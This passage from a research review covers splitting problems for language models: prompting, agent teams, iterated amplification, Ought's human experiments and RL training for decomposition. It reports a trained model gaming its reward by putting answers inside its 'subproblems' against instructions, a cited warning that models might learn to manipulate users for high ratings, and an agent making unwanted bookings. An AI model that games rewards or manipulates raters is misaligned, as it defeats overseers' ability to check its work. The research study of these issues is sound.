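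Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that splitting can beat a direct attempt only if two conditions hold. The probability of a correct split times the probability of a correct merge must be higher than the probability of solving the whole problem directly, and the model must be more likely to solve each piece than the whole. If the model solves the whole problem 85% of the time and gets the split and the merge right 92% of the time each, splitting is less accurate even if the model solves every piece, because the split and merge are both right only about 84.6% of the time (0.92 × 0.92).

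The first condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because more accurate direct answers leave less room for mistakes in splitting and merging. For stronger models, the crossing point should therefore come at longer problems. The proof assumes that the merge can't correct wrong pieces. In the experiments, the merging prompt allowed the model to fix mistakes, and the model sometimes solved the whole problem again while merging, so the conditions don't strictly apply to the tested system.

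### One model or several on linked questions

A question that links several facts is harder to divide than a list of words. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Tran and Kiela, tests both kinds of system on such questions with equal limits on reasoning tokens. The researchers tested four models on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets that require several facts, and used only the MuSiQue questions with four linked steps.

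In the parallel method, a planner proposes a few roughly independent subtasks, workers solve them with equal shares of the token budget, and a final call combines their results. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both sets. The last column shows a method in which several workers each answer the whole question and a judge picks one answer.

| Reasoning budget | Single call | Parallel subtasks | Sequential subtasks | Several whole answers |
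|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | 42.1% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Both kinds of splitting beat the single call only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any method to reason usefully. At 10,000 tokens, the single call scored higher than parallel subtasks in all eight pairings of model and question set, though the gap was under two points in five of them. The single call also used fewer reasoning tokens than the other systems, so the equal limits didn't put those systems at a disadvantage.

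The questions put parallel subtasks at a disadvantage because a later step often needs an earlier answer. The results are therefore good evidence against splitting questions whose steps depend on each other, but they don't show how well splitting works at equal cost when the parts are independent.

Even so, splitting got some questions right that the single call got wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the sequential method was right on 72 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the single call was right on 124. Always picking the correct answer when either method found it would have raised accuracy from the single call's 33% to 39%. Part of that gain is luck, because two runs of the same method would also get different questions right.

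Tran and Kiela argue that separate calls should become more useful when a model can't use its context well. They tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones or a mask symbol, the single call still did better than the sequential method, but at 70% the sequential method did better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single call did better at every level tested. Separate calls helped only with text much more damaged than most real documents, and they did not test parallel subtasks.

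### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The type of task mattered much more in a study of AI agents, which are models that work in a loop, using tools and reading the results before their next step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The study used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave a team the same maximum number of steps as a single agent.

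The team most like divide-and-conquer prompting has a coordinator that splits the task, gives the parts to other agents, and checks and combines their results. Unlike divide-and-conquer prompting, it can do this over several rounds. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Best of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
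| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Records of the runs show why the finance and planning results differed so much. In one financial task, separate agents looked into regulation and news, company filings, and effects on operations. None had to wait for the others, and a single agent working through the same material didn't cover enough of it. In a planning task, which was to craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The team used three agents, but only the one that did the crafting was necessary. Of the other two, one was assigned to the recipe and one to checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

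A team also needs a good way to combine results. In one design, the agents worked without communicating, and the program joined their outputs without checking them. This design had an average success rate of 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 46.3% for a team with a coordinator.

The paper describes all the systems as matched for reasoning tokens, but also reports that a single agent had about 3.1 times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the team must have used roughly three times as many tokens. Some of its gain on financial analysis may come from those extra tokens, but they can't alone explain why teams did so badly at planning.

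Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model identified the best design in 87% of held-out test cases. But the best team improved results on workplace tasks, where a single agent already succeeded well over 45% of the time, and the coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time. The interaction they used to derive the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The threshold is a rough guide at best, and whether the parts depend on each other seems to matter more.

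The researchers also mixed strong and weak models on web research. Teams did better when the strong models worked on the parts than when a strong model coordinated, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' results on mathematics.

### Do reasoning models already split problems?

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to use more computation to answer a question, treats a chain of thought as an implicit way of splitting a problem, as do Liu and colleagues. If that is right, a model trained to write long chains might not need an outside program to split its work.

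*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports counting experiments in which some models split the task themselves while reasoning, with mixed results. With reasoning switched on, two open gpt-oss models could count 64% and 113% more items. They listed the items again and kept subtotals, much as a program would by cutting the list into chunks. Gemma 4 26B also counted in groups, but it could count 40% fewer items with reasoning on. It counted, rejected its total, counted again in groups, and repeated this until it reached the token limit. Reasoning made no difference to two other models.

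On easy problems, a current model may already be so accurate that splitting can't improve its results. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty arithmetic problems of the same form as (3 + 4) × (9 − 2). The model solved each problem once in a single step and once by breaking it into three steps, and all 40 answers were correct.

The researchers still see a benefit in the split version, because another agent could check its intermediate results or take over one of its steps. On their measure of how many correct intermediate results a run produced, the split version scored 1.00 and the single-step version 0.37. The test's design largely explains that gap, since the single-step version wasn't meant to show intermediate results. Checking those results also requires something reliable to compare them with. In another experiment, the researchers planted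 faults in a chain of calculations. The model recovered from the harder kinds of fault 67% of the time when the prompt supplied a trusted earlier value, but only 8% when it didn't.

Stronger models haven't made splitting more useful on linked questions either. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit on reasoning. Newer models scored higher with both a single call and the sequential method, but the single call generally stayed slightly ahead. This fits Madhwal and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 lost accuracy when it answered sub-questions in separate calls.

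Liu, Arumugam and colleagues take the opposing view, that one chain of thought can't do everything well. They describe reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 as the simplest possible design, with a single module, and argue that many difficult problems still need several modules with set roles. They give examples of multi-module systems that worked, but don't compare those systems with a single model at equal cost.

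Prompts that require a lot of work provide better evidence for separate contexts. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Opus 5 lost accuracy on grouped science questions. A reasoning model may be able to divide such a job but still reason too little about each part. That isn't a problem for two sums and a product, which take little reasoning even in total.

GPT-5's results on long lists support the same conclusion. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab report that running GPT-5 as a recursive language model raised its OOLONG score by 12 points and its average cost from $0.14 to $0.43. The extra calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so the same design with GPT-5 throughout would probably have cost more. Costs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of $0.85.

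GPT-5 could have read the whole OOLONG list three times and taken a vote for the price of one recursive run. The researchers didn't test this, so the gain may partly reflect the larger budget. Voting is a much less plausible substitute on OOLONG-Pairs. GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing there at $0.16 per question, while the recursive system scored 58.0 at $0.33, so two GPT-5 attempts for about the same money would not come close.

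Access to tools explains only part of that difference. OpenCode, a coding agent that could read the text from a file, slightly outscored the recursive system on questions about codebases (64.0 to 62.0) and on research questions (94.0 to 91.3), but it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. A single capable agent was enough when the answer depended on a few files or documents, but not when it had to judge every entry and compare them all.

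## Can answers obtained by splitting train or check a stronger model?

Splitting can be worthwhile even if it costs several times as much as a single prompt, because a model can train on the merged answers and learn to give them in one call. Researchers at OpenAI made this work in 2018 on five artificial tasks, using splits they wrote themselves. The evidence for messier problems is much weaker. People who saw only part of a problem made many mistakes, and recent methods that train models to split have mostly relied on known answers or automatic tests.

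### Training without an answer key

Developers usually train a model on correct answers, or on scores from a person or program that can judge its answers. Neither is available for a question nobody can answer well, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Developers could instead train the model on something easier to measure, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that this can go badly wrong. For example, a model trained to raise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

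Their alternative, iterated amplification, is a loop:

1. A person splits a question into simpler ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the simpler questions.
3. The person merges the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that merged answer directly, without the split.
5. The loop repeats with the improved model.

For the transit question, one copy of the model might estimate costs while another works out which residents each design would serve. The person then decides how much each consideration matters, so the model can learn those value judgments along with the facts.

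At first the model answers at random and is no help. But the person can answer some easy questions alone, and once the model has learned those, it can help the person answer slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, the researchers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and merges answers, and this second model then produces the training answers.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still useful for training. So comparisons at equal cost matter less for training than for someone who pays for every split answer.

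The same kind of help could be used to check a model's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this amplified oversight. The aim is to judge an output as well as someone who understood all the model's reasons for it. In the paper's example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge, whose verdicts are then used for training.

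### One round on a permutation

One of the 2018 tasks uses a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to a different place. For example, a permutation σ of eight items might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The task is to find where 1 ends up after six applications of σ, written σ⁶(1).

Applying a permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again:

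σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find σ⁶(1), the splitting procedure first queries a copy of the model for σ³(1) and gets 2. It then queries for σ³(2) and gets 8, which is the merged answer. The model trains on the pair "σ⁶(1)" and "8". If the exponent is odd, the procedure needs to apply σ once more at the end.

Once the model can answer such six-step questions directly, the procedure can use it to answer questions with about twice as many steps. To find σ¹³(1), the procedure uses the model to get σ⁶(1), which is 8, and then σ⁶(8), which is 7. It then looks up σ(7), which is 4.

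The procedure can look up single applications, so it can answer questions about two or three without the model. Once the model has learned those, the procedure can answer questions about 4 to 7 applications, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. In the experiment these stages overlapped, because the program generated answers and trained the model at the same time.

Mistakes can build up from stage to stage. Suppose the model reproduces its training answers 99% of the time at every stage, and any wrong reply makes the merged answer wrong. Its accuracy would be 99% on 2 or 3 applications, 97% on 4 to 7, 93% on 8 to 15, 86% on 16 to 31 and 73% on 32 to 63. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version, with merged answers at each stage slightly less accurate than the model at the stage below.

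### Five tasks with known splits

The researchers replaced the person with a short program that could split each task. The table shows how many times they had to run the program to teach the second model to split tasks and merge the answers.

| Task | How the program splits it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find the values of those two | 6,000 |
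| Find the label shared by a group of linked points | Find a point closer to the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Only the splits for variables and patterns have independent pieces, as in divide-and-conquer prompting. In the other three splits, a later question depends on an earlier answer.

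For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers. The model trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers to the full questions, whereas iterated amplification needed only the demonstrations of splitting and the basic facts of each problem, such as where the permutation sends each item.

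This shows that the loop can be stable when every question has a good split. It doesn't show that people can find such splits for real questions, or that a model could learn to imitate them if they did. The researchers could tell that the method worked because the tasks had known correct answers. The training questions also covered every kind of simpler question that the splits would produce. For a real task, the developers would have to work out what those questions were.

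### Can people work on small parts of a problem?

Ought, the organisation behind factored cognition, tested whether people could solve problems this way. In autumn 2018, programmers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

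Altogether, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone was expected to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and so might have solved at least 32 in the same time. This comparison is rough because the players were new to the format and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. But longer chains had trouble too. In one chain of 41 people, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, probably because players couldn't understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

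Players in the relay took turns, and each could see everything written so far. Ought (2020) later tested a stricter separation, in which each person judged one step of an argument without seeing the others. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Some judges rated whether the smaller claims supported the main one, and others rated whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. The argument failed if any step failed.

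There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the arguments did help. The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings:

| Rule for accepting a step | False claims rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About three-quarters of judges think it more likely than not | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
| Almost no judge rates it below 23% | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

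The second row looks much better, but Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and few of the other possible rules performed as well.

Some false claims passed because the evidence against them was spread across the review. One claimed that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Other details in the review, such as one activist being a college graduate, made it clear that they were adults, but no short quotation was enough to show this. Judges also often failed to notice when a necessary piece of evidence was missing. Longer arguments with simpler steps might have helped, as Ought suggests, but they would also have given true claims more chances to fail.

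### Training models to split and solve

Models can get far more practice at splitting problems than Ought's volunteers could. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each mathematics problem, the model writes four lists of subproblems. It then attempts the problem eight times with each list, working through the subproblems in a single call each time.

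The researchers reward an attempt if its final answer is right. They reward a list of subproblems if it has the right format, contains enough subproblems and leads to at least one right answer. If no list leads to a right answer, they don't penalise any of the lists for that.

They first rewarded each list by the average accuracy of its eight attempts, but the model began solving the problem instead of just splitting it. When the task was to add 53.463 and 12.9873 and round the result, its "subproblems" contained the working and the answer, 66.450. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem, but lists that contained the answer led to more correct attempts and so earned higher rewards. Rewarding a list if at least one of its eight attempts was correct removed most of this incentive. Solving the problem early matters for oversight, because if a model decides the answer while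 splitting the problem, the split doesn't make the answer easier to check.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. For the last column, the researchers trained the model on only the hardest problems and allowed longer answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, before training | 5.6% | 42.7% | – |
| Splitting, before training | 0.4% | 40.2% | – |
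| Chain of thought, trained | 8.2% | 37.5% | 49.9% |
| Splitting, trained | 10.4% | 46.1% | 51.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 8.6 points is the difference between the two trained versions of Qwen3 4B in the middle column. But chain-of-thought training had made that model worse. Splitting gained 3.4 points over the model's chain of thought before training. On the hard problems, where chain-of-thought training worked well, splitting led by only 1.4 points. Its lead was larger when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. The model then got at least one right answer on 81.6% of problems with splitting, compared with 76.9% with chain of thought.

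Training with splitting also seemed to help the model when it didn't split. After training that used splitting only for the problems the model found hardest, its ordinary chains of thought were over 10% more accurate than after chain-of-thought training alone. Iterated amplification depends on this kind of improvement, but the comparison is again with chain-of-thought training that had lowered accuracy.

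The gains may not come from working through the subproblems one by one. After training on the hard problems, the model explicitly went through every subproblem in only 42.6% of its solutions. Rewarding only solutions that went through every subproblem raised that share to 92.1%, which would have made solutions easier to check, but it lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 45.2%.

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle et al., 2026) trains models to split programming problems into separate functions. The model writes each function without seeing the code for the others. If it writes eight versions of each of three functions, a program can combine those 24 short pieces of code into 8³ = 512 complete solutions. Running these against tests takes much less compute than having the model write 512 complete solutions.

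The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B found a working solution within a given number of tokens per problem.

| Tokens | Best method without splitting | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 46% | 48% |

Splitting was worse at small budgets and on easy problems, where the model could often write the whole program correctly. The model also used fewer functions as training went on, and with only one function, splitting would be the same as writing the whole program.

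Decugis and colleagues suggest using their method to solve hard problems and then training an ordinary model on the solutions, but they leave this for later work. It would be much like a round of iterated amplification, with tests taking the place of the person.

Other training teaches a model to split problems better when it answers. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reports that untrained models delegated poorly, sometimes passing the original question unchanged to a copy of themselves. After training on synthetic examples of good splits, a small Qwen model that read at most 8,000 tokens per call scored 56% on OOLONG lists of 80,000 tokens, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4 reading the whole text. With only 30 questions at each length, that small difference means little. At 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 led 56% to 46%. Further training with reinforcement learning didn't help, because the results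 were erratic and the model settled on simpler strategies that worked less well.

Such skills can carry over to longer texts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model to work as a recursive language model on texts of 64,000 tokens, and its performance also improved on texts of a million tokens.

### Does training on the parts improve the whole?

Developers might want to train a model only on small pieces of a problem if those are easier to check, but the pieces may be faulty. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports that 21.6% of the subproblems generated for training failed at least one formal check.

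A model can also learn the parts of a task well and still fail at the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tests this with operations on lists and other data structures. One operation might be to insert 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. A whole task might be to take the same list, insert 4 after the 2, delete the first number and then insert 5 in second place, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

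Training on single operations usually made models better at them but helped little with whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved both. The gap was largest when a task had separate branches whose results the model had to combine. On these tasks, models were almost perfect at single operations, but those trained only on single operations quickly fell to near zero on whole tasks as the tasks grew. A small test on calling software tools showed the same pattern.

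Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found a weakness in training on whole solutions. They trained one model on complete records of problems solved recursively, and another on the same records split so that each subproblem had its own context. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On problems only modestly longer, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. A model trained on complete records can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can be perfect on complete records and still fail a subproblem given on its own.

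These results can both be right. Training on single operations gave the models no practice at carrying results from one step to the next. The isolated contexts that Yang and colleagues used included the calls that split problems and combined the answers. Training on pieces may therefore work if the pieces include splitting the problem and combining the answers, as they do in iterated amplification.

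Steps that are reasonable on their own can still combine into a bad result. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. Asking people what they like, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and booking a table are all reasonable steps. But if the agent books a table at every restaurant anyone likes before looking for one that suits the whole group, it makes many unwanted reservations. Someone who checked each step separately would miss this. Simpler steps could make the problem worse, because more of the difficulty would lie in combining them.

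### When does the loop stop improving the model?

Iterated amplification improves a model only while the merged answers are more accurate than those the model gives alone. Suppose a question has two pieces, the model gets each one right 97% of the time, and the merge is right 98% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the merged answer is right about 92% of the time (0.98 × 0.97²). A model that answers the whole question correctly 60% of the time can learn a lot from such answers. Once it reaches 92%, they no longer help, and a model that started at 95% would probably get worse.

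To improve further, the model has to get better at answering the pieces or combining the answers, because splitting only helps when accuracy on the pieces is above the break-even point. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on factual questions when it answered the sub-questions in separate calls, so training it on those answers would probably make it less accurate. GPT-5 did far better on OOLONG-Pairs as a recursive language model than alone, so those answers look more promising for training.

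Developers can make these comparisons only because someone knows the right answers. For questions that nobody can judge, developers would have to assume that a gain measured on other questions carries over. Mai and colleagues suggest testing that assumption on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The non-experts would give feedback on the parts, and the researchers would then measure how good the complete solutions were.
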